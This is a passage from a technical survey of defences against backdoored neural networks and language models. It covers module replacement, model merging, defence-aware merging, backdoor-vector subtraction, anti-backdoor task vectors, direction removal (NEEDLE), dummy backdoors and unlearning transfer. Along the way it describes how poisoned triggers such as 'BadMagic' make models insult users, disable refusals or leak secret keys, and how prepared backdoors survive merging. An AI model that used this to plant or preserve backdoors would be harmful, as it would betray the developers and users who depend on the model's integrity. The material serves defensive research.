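The backdoors were gone or nearly gone, but each repaired model made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary sentences as a model that was never poisoned. The results do not include the proxies' scores, so it is unclear whether the repaired models are better than the proxies that supplied their replacement modules.

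### Poison in the "clean" set

GMS only takes measurements on its reference data, whereas I-BAU trains on it, so GMS should tolerate much more poison. The "clean" set in the main experiments already contained about 20% poison, and Tong and colleagues then raised that share for BadNet.

| Poison in the "clean" set | SST-2: accuracy / ASR | AG News: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6% / 3.4% | 91.8% / 2.4% |
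| 20% | 91.1% / 4.3% | 91.6% / 3.6% |
| 40% | 89.1% / 5.2% | 91.6% / 3.6% |
| 70% | 89.1% / 5.2% | 88.7% / 1.4% |
| 80% | 89.1% / 5.2% | 94.6% / 99.8% |
| 90% | 89.1% / 5.2% | 94.8% / 99.8% |

On SST-2, GMS still removes the backdoor even at 90%. The repaired model has the same accuracy as the IMDB proxy, 89.1%, but its ASR is 5.2%, or 23 of the 444 triggered test sentences, compared with 7.4%, or about 33, for the proxy. GMS therefore did not return the proxy unchanged. Its search also never scores the full replacement, because the first round already restores part of the backdoored model. Still, the results are identical from 40% to 90%, so the search probably chose the same pattern each time, taking nearly everything from the proxy. A defender in that position gains almost nothing over using the proxy.

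Tong and colleagues' analysis of the score helps to explain both columns. Let $\rho$ be the share of poison in the "clean" set and $\lambda$ the share of the "poisoned" set that really is poisoned. Apart from a constant, the score is then

$$\bigl[\alpha(1-\rho)-(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda)\bigr]\,\text{ACC}-\bigl[(1-\alpha)\lambda-\alpha\rho\bigr]\,\text{ASR},$$

where ACC and ASR are the candidate's true accuracy and attack success rate. Both brackets have to be positive. If the first turns negative, the score rewards mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the second does, it rewards the backdoor.

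With $\alpha=0.4$, the first condition becomes $\rho<1.5\lambda-0.5$. Contamination must then stay below 100% if the "poisoned" set contains only poisoned examples, and below 25% if half of it is clean. The second condition is looser, $\rho<1.5\lambda$. Accuracy fell on SST-2, as expected if the first bracket had become negative or very small. On AG News, the search returned essentially the backdoored model once contamination reached 80%, as expected if the second bracket had changed sign. That fits a "poisoned" set that was about half clean, for which the second condition's limit is about 75%.

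A random sample from a training set with 20% poison will not end up with 80%. The more practical danger is a bad "poisoned" set. In the one test of this, Tong and colleagues gave GMS only clean data. On SST-2, it reached an ASR of 4.7%, but its accuracy was 88.3%, lower than the proxy's. If both sets came from the same clean data, then $\rho=\lambda=0$ and the first bracket is −0.2, so the search rewarded lower accuracy.

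Better data mainly helps accuracy. With a truly clean set and a truly poisoned one, GMS kept 95.6% accuracy against BadNet on SST-2, the same as a never-poisoned model, compared with 93.6% for the usual rough sets. The ASR was between 3% and 4.5% in both cases.

### When the proxy has a backdoor

In the next table, the last column gives accuracy and the ASR of the suspect model's trigger after GMS.

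| Suspect model | Proxy | Proxy alone | After GMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | SST-2, HiddenKiller | 95.4% / 7.9% | 95.3% / 4.5% |
| SST-2, HiddenKiller | SST-2, BadNet | 95.6% / 17.1% | 95.9% / 14.0% |
| SST-2, BadNet | IMDB, BadNet with other trigger words | 87.7% / 8.6% | 87.8% / 6.8% |
| SST-2, BadNet | IMDB, BadNet with the same trigger words | 90.1% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 100.0% |

When both models have the identical trigger, GMS fails completely. Every candidate has an ASR of about 100%, so the first term of the score is always near zero and the search optimizes only for accuracy, which leads it back to the suspect model. The defender would at least notice the failure, because the estimated ASR would never fall. Tong and colleagues consider an exact match rare in practice, though it would be less rare if both developers had used the same poisoned public dataset.

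The first three rows don't establish their conclusion that a backdoored proxy is safe as long as its backdoor differs, because those rows only give the ASR of the suspect model's trigger. The "poisoned" set comes from the suspect model's training data, so the score doesn't measure a backdoor introduced by the proxy. The search also begins with all of the proxy's modules in place, and nothing in it favors swapping out the ones that carry the proxy's backdoor. In the third row, the repaired model is within 0.1 points of the proxy's accuracy and may well respond to the proxy's trigger words too. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a compromised second model may introduce its own risks.

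### Who can use it

GMS suits a company that learns of a backdoor in its own released model and still has some of the training data. The company could also filter the data and retrain, which works better for obvious triggers. Z-Def, for example, cut the ASR of BadNet on SST-2 to 4.6% and kept accuracy at 96.1%. But it barely reduced the ASR of LWS, and a company that doesn't know the attack can't tell whether filtering would work. Retraining a large model also takes far longer than four minutes.

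Most people who downloaded the model cannot use guided replacement, because they lack the training data and cannot estimate the ASR from clean data alone. An exception is someone whose users have reported inputs that trigger the backdoor, since Tong and colleagues say a small set of such reports can serve as the "poisoned" set.

A defender who lacks the data for a search can also reuse a pattern that someone else has found. Tong and colleagues took the pattern from their search against BadNet and applied it to models with the three other backdoors, again with the IMDB proxy. On SST-2, it left an ASR of 9.8% for InsertSent, 22.3% for LWS and 13.2% for HiddenKiller. These rates are higher than after a fresh search for each attack, especially for LWS, but far lower than after averaging with the same proxy. They call this a universal strategy for each task that requires no access to the victim's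 data. Someone still has to run the first search for each task with poisoned data and a backdoored model, and a defender who reuses the pattern cannot measure whether it has worked on a different suspect model.

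## Merging that passes backdoors on, and defences for merged models

Most people merge models to get one model that can do several jobs, not to remove a backdoor. For example, they might combine a traffic-sign classifier with a satellite-image classifier that started from the same pre-trained weights. Such a merge should keep abilities that only one of the models has, which may include responding to a backdoor trigger.

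### What survives when every model has its own task

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP. Two classify satellite images (RESISC45 and EuroSAT), two classify digits (MNIST and SVHN), one classifies car models (Cars) and one textures (DTD). The researchers planted backdoors in both satellite classifiers with TrojViT, an attack made for vision transformers, and left the other four clean. In the table, AdaMerging learns from unlabelled images how much each layer of each model should count, and Concrete also learns which weights to leave out. SAU is the clean-data defence described earlier, applied here after merging. The last row is the researchers' own defence.

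| Models | Accuracy on six tasks | RESISC45 ASR | EuroSAT ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, none poisoned | 91.2% | 42.1% | 24.4% |
| Separate, two backdoored | 89.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Plain average | 71.5% | 86.2% | 100.0% |
| TIES | 74.6% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| AdaMerging | 85.5% | 54.9% | 91.5% |
| Concrete | 85.9% | 46.0% | 95.7% |
| SAU after merging | 85.7% | 54.2% | 91.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 43.4% | 85.6% |

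Averaging six models, four of them clean, did not weaken the EuroSAT backdoor. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, averaging six models for the same task nearly eliminated most backdoors.

Yang and colleagues also report that backdoors spread to tasks whose own models are clean, but their main example, SVHN, is weak evidence. The ASR on SVHN was 36.2% for the separate clean model and 73.2% after plain averaging. Averaging also cut accuracy from 96.3% to 66.0%, and a model that makes more mistakes will predict the attacker's class more often. AdaMerging kept accuracy at 92.5%, and its ASR was 38.2%, almost the same as the separate model's.

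A comparison of two of their experiments is more convincing. When they moved the backdoors from the satellite classifiers to the MNIST and Cars classifiers, the ASR on SVHN rose from 73.2% to 89.4% under plain averaging and from 38.2% to 53.1% under AdaMerging, while accuracy hardly changed. MNIST and SVHN are both digit datasets, so a backdoor does seem to spread to a closely related task.

### Why averaging works in one case and not the other

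The margin example from the section on averaging explains part of the difference. There, the clean margin was 2, the backdoor's push $b$ was 7, and four models for the same task were enough. Split the clean margin into $c_0=1$, which the pre-trained model already has, and $c_1=1$, which fine-tuning adds. Models for the same task all supply $c_1$, so averaging preserves it. If the other models learned unrelated tasks, only the suspect model supplies $c_1$, and averaging $n$ models shrinks it together with the backdoor, which leaves a margin of

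$$c_0+\frac{c_1-b}{n}=1-\frac{6}{n}.$$

Now the defender needs seven models. If the pre-trained model cannot do the task at all, $c_0$ is zero and no number of models is enough.

The merging weights matter too. Task arithmetic, a common way to merge models for different tasks, often gives every task vector a fixed weight of 0.3, however many there are. Weights of $1/n$ would dilute the skills too much. In the example, a weight of 0.3 gives a margin of $1+0.3\,(1-7)=-0.8$, so the backdoor keeps working even in a merge of a hundred models.

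The attacker may also have planned for merging. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary backdoors had an ASR below 20% after merging, while backdoors designed to survive it exceeded 90%, even on tasks that came from other people's models. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack called MergeBackdoor, in which models whose own ASR is no better than random guessing can produce a merged model with a high ASR. Testing every model before merging is therefore not enough, and a defender who averages untrusted models to clean one of them could in principle create a backdoor that none of them showed.

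Pawlak and colleagues compared ordinary and prepared backdoors in both kinds of merge. They combined one backdoored CLIP classifier with five clean ones, giving each a weight of 0.2. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR). ImageNet100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Merged models | CIFAR-100, BadNets | CIFAR-100, BadMerging | ImageNet100, BadNets | ImageNet100, BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
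| Six for the same task | 0.3% | 34.9% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| Six for different tasks | 2.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

The BadNets backdoor disappeared even when the tasks differed, perhaps because CLIP can recognise many of these classes without fine-tuning, which corresponds to a large $c_0$. The prepared backdoor survived almost completely when the tasks differed, and on ImageNet100 it also survived when they were the same. A plain average of ten ImageNet100 models, nine of them clean, still had an ASR of 84.0%. Arora and colleagues never merged a backdoored model with that many clean ones, so their good results hold for attackers who did not expect averaging.

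Pawlak and colleagues attribute this resilience to what they call inherent triggers. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that a model responds to only after being trained to do so. An inherent trigger exploits a weakness that the public pre-trained model already has. It therefore works to some degree even when all the merged models are clean, and averaging cannot dilute the weakness because every model inherited it from the same weights. Inherent triggers also raise the benign floor, sometimes a great deal, so a high ASR after merging does not show how much of the attack came from the poisoned model.

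### DAM: learning which weights to reset

Defence-Aware Merging (DAM), the method of Yang and colleagues, looks for weights to return to their pre-trained values while it merges the models. It learns a mask $M$ with one value between 0 and 1 for every weight, and applies it to all the task vectors $\tau_j$. Apart from a rescaling step, the merged weights are

$$W(M)=W_0+\sum_j \lambda_j\,(M\odot\tau_j).$$

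Where the mask is zero, the merged model has the pre-trained weight, which DAM assumes to be clean. The method chooses the mask by solving

$$\min_M\sum_i\Big[L\big(W(M),D_i\big)+\alpha\,L\big(W(M),D_i+\Delta_i\big)\Big].$$

$D_i$ stands for the unlabelled test images of task $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is a single pattern added to all of them as a substitute for the unknown trigger. Training alternates between adjusting the patterns, the merging weights $\lambda_j$ and the mask. The paper's theory uses one mask for conflicts between tasks and another for backdoors, but the implementation uses the same mask for both.

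Without labels, $L$ cannot measure errors, so it measures entropy, which is low when the model is confident. This is a reasonable substitute on ordinary images, where confident predictions tend to be right. It is harder to justify on triggered images, because a backdoored model that confidently chooses the attacker's class also has low entropy. As the paper describes the procedure, the searches for the pattern and the mask both lower this entropy, so nothing in the formula pushes the model away from the attacker's class, and support for DAM has to come from the experiments.

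DAM's gain in those experiments was modest. In the table above, it brought the ASR on RESISC45 to within about a point of the floor but left it at 85.6% on EuroSAT, where the floor is 24.4%. Its mean ASR over the two tasks was 64.5%, compared with 70.8% for Concrete, which does not try to remove backdoors. With four backdoored models out of six, the mean ASR on the four affected tasks was 34.0% for DAM, 38.9% for SAU and 44.5% for Concrete, against a floor of 22.4%. With a larger version of CLIP and two backdoored models, the figures were 22.8% for DAM, 24.1% for SAU and 25.2% for Concrete, against a floor of 9.4%.

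Yang and colleagues also tried merging without masks, learning only the merging weights. With two backdoored models, the average ASR over the six tasks was 37.1%, compared with 35.8% for the full method. With four, it was 40.7%, compared with 36.1%.

Extra clean models lowered the ASR more than DAM's mask did. Adding a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks and averaging the weights gave an average ASR of 29.5%, lower than DAM achieved without those models. DAM with the extra models reached 24.5%. A defender who can find a second model for the affected task should therefore try adding it first, but defenders aren't told which task is affected.

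DAM needs unlabelled images from every task in the merge, so it is not data-free. The experiments used test images for this, so the published figures may be somewhat better than a user would get on new images. DAM is also close to retraining. It never fine-tunes the weights directly, but it uses gradient descent to adjust as many mask values as there are weights, which took 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

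### Subtracting a backdoor that the defender planted

Pawlak and colleagues treat a backdoor as a task vector of its own. If $W_b$ are the weights of a model trained with a backdoor and $W_c$ those of a model trained on the same task without one, the backdoor vector is

$$v=W_b-W_c.$$

Adding $v$ to a clean model installs the backdoor. The defender does not have the vector for the unknown backdoor, but can plant a known one, such as a white square, in a model started from the same pre-trained weights. The defence, injection backdoor vector subtraction (IBVS), computes the known backdoor's vector and subtracts it from the merged weights $W_m$:

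$$W'=W_m-\lambda v.$$

This can only work if the known and unknown backdoors change the weights in similar ways. Pawlak and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67 between vectors from BadNets and BadMerging backdoors. Part of that similarity may come from how the vectors are calculated. If both are calculated by subtracting the same clean model, they share a term, which would give them a similarity of about 0.5 even if their other terms were unrelated and the same size as the shared one. The defender's vector and the attacker's backdoor come from separate training runs and would not share this term.

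To see what a partial overlap does, describe every change to the weights by three numbers, for its strength along the unknown backdoor, along the clean skill and in any other direction. Let the merged model's change be $(3,6,0)$ and the defender's vector $(2,1,2)$. The similarity between the defender's vector and the backdoor is $2/3$, at the top of the measured range. Subtracting the vector once gives

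$$(3,6,0)-(2,1,2)=(1,5,-2).$$

The backdoor has lost two thirds of its strength and the skill one sixth. The model has also changed by $-2$ in a direction unrelated to either, which could affect any task. Removing the backdoor completely requires $\lambda=1.5$ and leaves $(0,4.5,-3)$, with a quarter of the skill lost. Using $\lambda=2$ gives $(-1,4,-4)$, which removes a third of the skill and pushes the backdoor component past zero. The overlap with the skill is expected because $W_b$ and $W_c$ come from two training runs that differ in more than the trigger.

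The next table gives accuracy and ASR for merges of ten models for the same task, one of them with a BadMerging backdoor.

| Strength $\lambda$ | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ASR | ImageNet100: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% / 27.3% | 85.9% / 84.0% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% / 25.6% | 85.9% / 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 89.6% / 20.7% | 85.5% / 66.8% |
| 0.5 | 89.1% / 11.1% | 85.2% / 50.7% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, but at the highest strength half of the triggered ImageNet100 images were still classified as the attacker's target class. Against a stronger version of the attack, subtraction with $\lambda=0.3$ lowered the ASR only from 97.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR-100 and left it practically unchanged on ImageNet100, at above 99%. Pawlak and colleagues fairly describe their method as a simple baseline for further work.

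IBVS is retraining-free because it only applies a subtraction to the deployed model, but the defender must train two other models on labelled data. Any labelled dataset will do, and the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's data, trigger or target. Tuning $\lambda$ by its effect on accuracy would also require labelled images for the merged model's own task.

### Adding an anti-backdoor task vector

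Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that direct subtraction cannot balance removal against accuracy, because the weights that serve the backdoor are hard to separate from those that serve the tasks. Their own method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an extra model to resist triggers and mixes it into the merge. If $\tau_m$ is the merged model's task vector and $\tau_a$ that of the anti-backdoor model, the result is

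$$W'=W_0+(1-\alpha)\,\tau_m+\alpha\,\tau_a.$$

The training uses a "shadow dataset" of 10,000 labelled images drawn at random from ImageNet-1K. LFPM first builds a substitute for the unknown trigger. It splits the merged model's features (the numbers from which the model computes its answer) into a part that predicts the correct label for the shadow images and a remainder that does not. It then learns a small addition to the input, called a visual prompt, that strongly changes the remainder but leaves the label part almost unchanged. A trigger should have a similar effect, since it overrides the correct answer without removing the image's content.

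The second stage trains the anti-backdoor model to give the right label in spite of the prompt, even after it has been mixed with the backdoored merge:

$$\min_{\theta_a}\;\max_{\|\Delta P\|\le r}\;L\Big(h\big((1-\alpha)\,g(x'';\theta_m)+\alpha\,g(x'';\theta_a)\big),\,y\Big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_a$ are the weights of the two models, $g$ computes their features, and $h$ turns features into an answer. The image $x''$ carries the prompt plus a small change $\Delta P$ chosen to do the most harm. The structure is the same as in I-BAU.

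The formula mixes the two models' features, whereas the finished defence mixes their weights. The two are nearly equivalent if the models are close together and the network responds smoothly to changes between them. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_a-\theta_m\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the response curves. The bound is largest at $\alpha=0.5$. When they checked trained models, the approximation held only for $\alpha$ from about 0.6 to 1, yet they used 0.5 for the BadMerging tests. The theory motivates the method, then, but does not guarantee those results.

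The table shows average clean accuracy over six tasks and the ASR on the attacked task for BadMerging backdoors. In each merge, the attacker contributed a model for a different task from the one attacked. The last column uses a larger version of CLIP.

| Models | Cars, first set of tasks | Cars, second set | CIFAR-10, third set | Cars, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 83.2% / 79.3% | 85.4% / 79.3% | 92.4% / 10.6% | 90.6% / 0.4% |
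| Merged, no defence | 63.6% / 98.4% | 71.9% / 94.9% | 82.1% / 100.0% | 65.0% / 85.0% |
| IBVS | 42.9% / 64.2% | 60.0% / 69.5% | 61.8% / 32.9% | 58.7% / 90.3% |
| LFPM | 58.7% / 0.5% | 73.3% / 2.4% | 80.7% / 10.4% | 61.9% / 0.9% |

IBVS lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on the first set of tasks and still left an ASR of 64.2%. On the larger model it even raised the ASR. This supports the criticism, but the accuracy figures are much worse than those of Pawlak and colleagues partly because Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2.0, at least four times as high as any value in the table of strengths. They chose this value by tuning and considered it a good balance. The kind of merge also matters, because in a merge of ten models for one task, nine clean models also supply the skill that the subtraction damages, whereas here each skill comes mainly from one model. Across the two papers, weak subtraction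 left much of the attack in place and strong subtraction badly damaged the model.

The separate Cars classifier had not been poisoned, yet it assigned 79.3% of triggered images to the attacker's class. LFPM brought the merged model down to 0.5%, so it must have repaired a weakness in the original CLIP weights as well as whatever the attacker added. The 10.4% ASR on CIFAR-10 is equally good, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class and the figure appears to count them. That would also explain why the separate clean classifier scored 10.6%.

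LFPM stood out less against LoBAM, an attack that uses LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. On the first set of tasks, LFPM gave 54.5% accuracy and a 3.8% ASR. SAM, a general training method to which Zhu and colleagues gave the same learned prompts, reached 53.7% and 3.2%. IBVS reduced the ASR to 8.6%, but accuracy fell to 38.8%, from 58.4% without a defence. The comparison does not include DAM.

Two further tests made the attack harder to remove. When two of the six models carried backdoors against different tasks, LFPM lowered the average ASR from 91.9% to 5.3% and accuracy from 69.0% to 67.7%. LFPM left an ASR of 2.4% against an attacker who knew how it works, while PAM, a method related to SAM, left 18.1%.

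Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Removing the feature split lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 55.2%, though the ASR was still only 3.9%. Removing the steps that train for robustness at different mixtures of the two models raised accuracy to 61.6%, but the ASR was 39.9%. Most of the protection therefore comes from training the anti-backdoor model together with the merge it is meant to repair.

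LFPM needs data, but the data are easy to get. It uses already labelled images from a public collection, and these need not match any of the merged tasks. The researchers assume the images are clean and do not test a poisoned shadow set. A defender would also have to choose $\alpha$. The researchers set it to 0.5 for BadMerging and 0.8 for LoBAM, but a defender who did not know the attack could not choose the value this way.

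LFPM also requires retraining in practice. Its anti-backdoor model starts as a mixture that includes the merged model, trains for five passes through the shadow data, and then makes up half or more of the final weights. This took 19 minutes in the researchers' tests. IBVS took 3.7 hours because it has to train two models, but a defender could reuse the resulting vector for other merges that start from the same pre-trained weights. An LFPM vector is fitted to one merge, so a defender who adds another model has to train it again.

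## Generative language models: knowledge of the trigger in place of clean data

Almost every defence so far repairs a classifier, which can fail only by choosing the wrong label from a short list. A model that writes free text can fail in many more ways, and a trigger may make it insult the user, refuse a harmless request, comply with a dangerous one or insert an unwanted line into a program. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

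Several of the earlier defences, including Neural Cleanse and module switching, find the attacker's target by checking each class the model can output. Generative language models have no short list of classes, and nobody can check every piece of text they might produce. Iwahana and colleagues, in their 2026 work on dummy backdoors, call the range of possible attack goals essentially unbounded.

Attack success is also harder to measure, and researchers usually search the output for keywords. For a backdoor that causes refusals, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, count any response that contains phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not", so a few ordinary answers count as successful attacks. For a backdoor that disables refusals, Iwahana and colleagues count every response without a refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would have an attack success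 rate of zero, the best possible score for a defense.

There is little evidence on merging for generative language models. Arora and colleagues averaged pairs of instruction-following models to defend against three attacks. In their other experiments, they used their seven-billion-parameter models as classifiers, as did Tong and colleagues. The newer work on text generation mostly relies on knowing something about the attack.

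### Removing a direction

NEEDLE, a method by Kim and colleagues, requires the defender to know the trigger and how to insert it into a prompt. It edits the weights directly, without training or a clean copy of the model.

A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. NEEDLE runs the model on 100 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger, and averages the numbers separately over the two sets of responses. For each layer, it takes the difference between the two averages, removes any part that points along the average without the trigger, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $b$.

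The simplest repair changes each matrix $W$ that writes a layer's output, so that nothing it writes points along $b$:

$$W'=W-b\,(b^{\top}W).$$

Kim and colleagues tried this on a version of Gemma, Google's open model, with a backdoor that produces insults. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse, so removing it also weakens them.

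NEEDLE therefore also compares 100 refused and 100 answered responses to harmful requests, and extracts four directions associated with refusing. With these as the columns of $R$, the edit becomes

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b.$$

Here $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal directions. The edit removes the layer's output along $b$ and leaves its output along the refusal directions unchanged.

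Take two dimensions, with refusal along $(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, and suppose that a layer writes $(2,1)$. Its strength along $b$ is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. The simple repair subtracts $2b$ and leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, so the refusal part drops from 2 to 0.8. For NEEDLE, $u=(0,0.8)$ and the result is

$$(2,1)-\frac{2}{0.64}\,(0,0.8)=(2,-1.5).$$

This has no strength along $b$, since $0.6\times2-0.8\times1.5=0$, and the refusal part is still 2.

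In this example, the protection increases the size of the edit from 2 to 2.5. The closer $b$ lies to the refusal directions, the shorter $u$ becomes and the more the layer's output has to change. On Qwen, the other model family in the tests, the average overlap was 0.17 for a backdoor that inserts code, 0.59 for one that produces insults and 0.86 for one whose output is itself a refusal. An overlap of 0.86 makes the edit about twice as large as the simple edit.

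NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the input to later layers, so after each one the method also adjusts a matrix slightly to restore the refusal signal. It calculates this adjustment by solving a regression directly.

The method requires no retraining, but it still needs ordinary prompts, harmful prompts and a separate classifier to sort refusals from answers. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the suspect model generates all the responses.

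### Two model families and six attacks

Kim and colleagues tested versions of Gemma and Qwen with about four billion parameters. The attacks combine three goals with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and an opening line that gives the current year. The table shows the ASR before any defence, after NEEDLE and after overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT). OSFT also uses the trigger, inserting it into 100 ordinary prompts and training the model to give the normal answers.

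| Goal and trigger | Gemma: before / NEEDLE / OSFT | Qwen: before / NEEDLE / OSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 100% / 3.0% / 0.0% | 100% / 2.0% / 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 100% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 100% / 1.0% / 0.0% |
| Refusal, word | 100% / 0.0% / 0.5% | 97.5% / 11.5% / 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 100% / 6.5% / 0.5% | 99.0% / 15.5% / 0.5% |
| Secret key in code, word | 98.5% / 0.0% / 84.0% | 99.0% / 0.0% / 85.5% |
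| Secret key in code, year | 98.5% / 0.0% / 91.5% | 99.0% / 0.0% / 90.0% |
| Average | 99.5% / 1.7% / 29.4% | 99.1% / 5.0% / 29.6% |

NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR of the five defences in the paper, none of which uses merging. Its lead over OSFT comes entirely from the code attacks, whose backdoors respond only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The comparison on these attacks is uneven because NEEDLE used coding prompts, while OSFT trained on the same general instructions as for the other attacks, so the backdoor was probably inactive in most of OSFT's training examples. On the other four attacks, OSFT left an average ASR of 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE.

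Before any defence, 1.3% of Gemma's responses and 1.9% of Qwen's matched the attacker's target without the trigger. These are roughly the lowest rates a defence could be expected to reach. NEEDLE reached this level on average for Gemma, but part of the refusal backdoor survived in Qwen.

Direct editing damages the model's refusals less than OSFT does. In the four models with a refusal backdoor, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose by about 2 to 9 points after NEEDLE and by 12 to 19 after OSFT, which had trained only on helpful answers. NEEDLE's worst case was still a rise from 6.8% to 15.9%. For Qwen, the paper reports an average fall of 3.7 points, but only because one model's rate dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. The rate rose by an average of 1.2 points in the other five Qwen models.

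The models' other abilities hardly changed. Across tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, NEEDLE lowered Gemma's score by 0.5% and Qwen's by 0.7%, while OSFT raised both scores slightly. NEEDLE also cut the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a Gemma model three times as large, and to between 2% and 5% in models in which the attacker had trained every weight rather than a small LoRA addition.

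Two studies of language-switching backdoors help explain why the choice of direction matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detect a trigger almost perfectly but do not necessarily control what the model does. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues report that removing a direction computed from the last token of the prompt, instead of from the response, left Gemma's ASR at 100%. A defender who knows the trigger would see such a failure immediately and could try another setting.

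The second study suggests that the overlap with refusals is not unusual. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten attention heads that respond most to a language-switching trigger and the ten that matter most for the model's ordinary choice of output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on model size. Removing such a backdoor could therefore damage the model's ability to use French or German.

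### Planting a dummy backdoor

A defender who knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger can plant a second backdoor with the same goal and then remove it. Iwahana and colleagues expected this to remove the original backdoor too, because two backdoors with the same goal change a model's internal activity in similar ways.

Their main tests use backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. To plant the dummy, the defender trains the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The defender then trains the model on 200 triggered requests paired with refusals. Together, the steps take under nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the ASR of the unknown backdoor before and after, and the average helpfulness score out of ten.

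| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% / 1.0% | 92.9% / 7.1% | 77.8% / 2.0% | 5.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% / 1.0% | 87.9% / 3.0% | 74.7% / 1.0% | 5.1 / 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% / 0.0% | 86.9% / 1.0% | 54.5% / 0.0% | 4.6 / 4.1 |

These results come from single runs on 99 test prompts. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness, but Mistral's score fell by about a tenth.

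Some of the improvement may come from extra training in refusing, which would lower this ASR whether or not it affected the backdoor. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals alone, without a dummy, left ASRs of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers, so refusal training is not enough. The comparison lacks a model trained to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first learning to obey them, so it does not isolate the effect of planting the dummy.

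The style results need careful interpretation because an archaic style seems to work as an attack even without a backdoor for it. In models whose only backdoor responded to a random string, rewriting harmful requests in the style of the Bible got past refusals 77% to 86% of the time. If Shakespearean English does the same, the success rate in that column would be very high even without a backdoor, and the defence would have reduced it far below that level by making the models more cautious than they were before the poisoning.

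The defender also has to guess the backdoor's goal correctly. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that produces insults in the same training run as an unknown backdoor that disables refusals. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's ASR only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, and left it at about 83% on Mistral. When both backdoors produced insults, removing the dummy cut the unknown backdoor's ASRs on Mistral from 96% or more to at most 3%, though helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to 4.0.

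### Unlearning one trigger and losing others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one backdoor does sometimes carry over to others with different goals. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two of the backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two changed all letters to upper or lower case.

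To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web passages, left the text that followed unchanged, and trained the model on the set, which taught it to ignore the trigger. The training lasted only 20 steps, but each step used 1,024 long passages, for a total of about 84 million tokens. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the other backdoors.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, whose ASR had been close to 100%. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, and their ASRs stayed near 100% on average when the training targeted another kind of backdoor. Training on the same web text without a trigger had no effect on any of the eight backdoors, so the transfer did not come from ordinary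 forgetting.

The Gaperon models are a harder test because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. In the larger model, removing either backdoor still removed the other.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every component $\ell$ of the network on triggered text. For two removals $i$ and $j$, with average changes $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar d_j^{(\ell)}$, they define the distance

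$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

Removing one backdoor tended to remove another when the resulting changes were close, by this measure, to those from removing the other directly. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. The ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold and then dropped sharply. However, a defender cannot use the measure to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires having already removed that backdoor.

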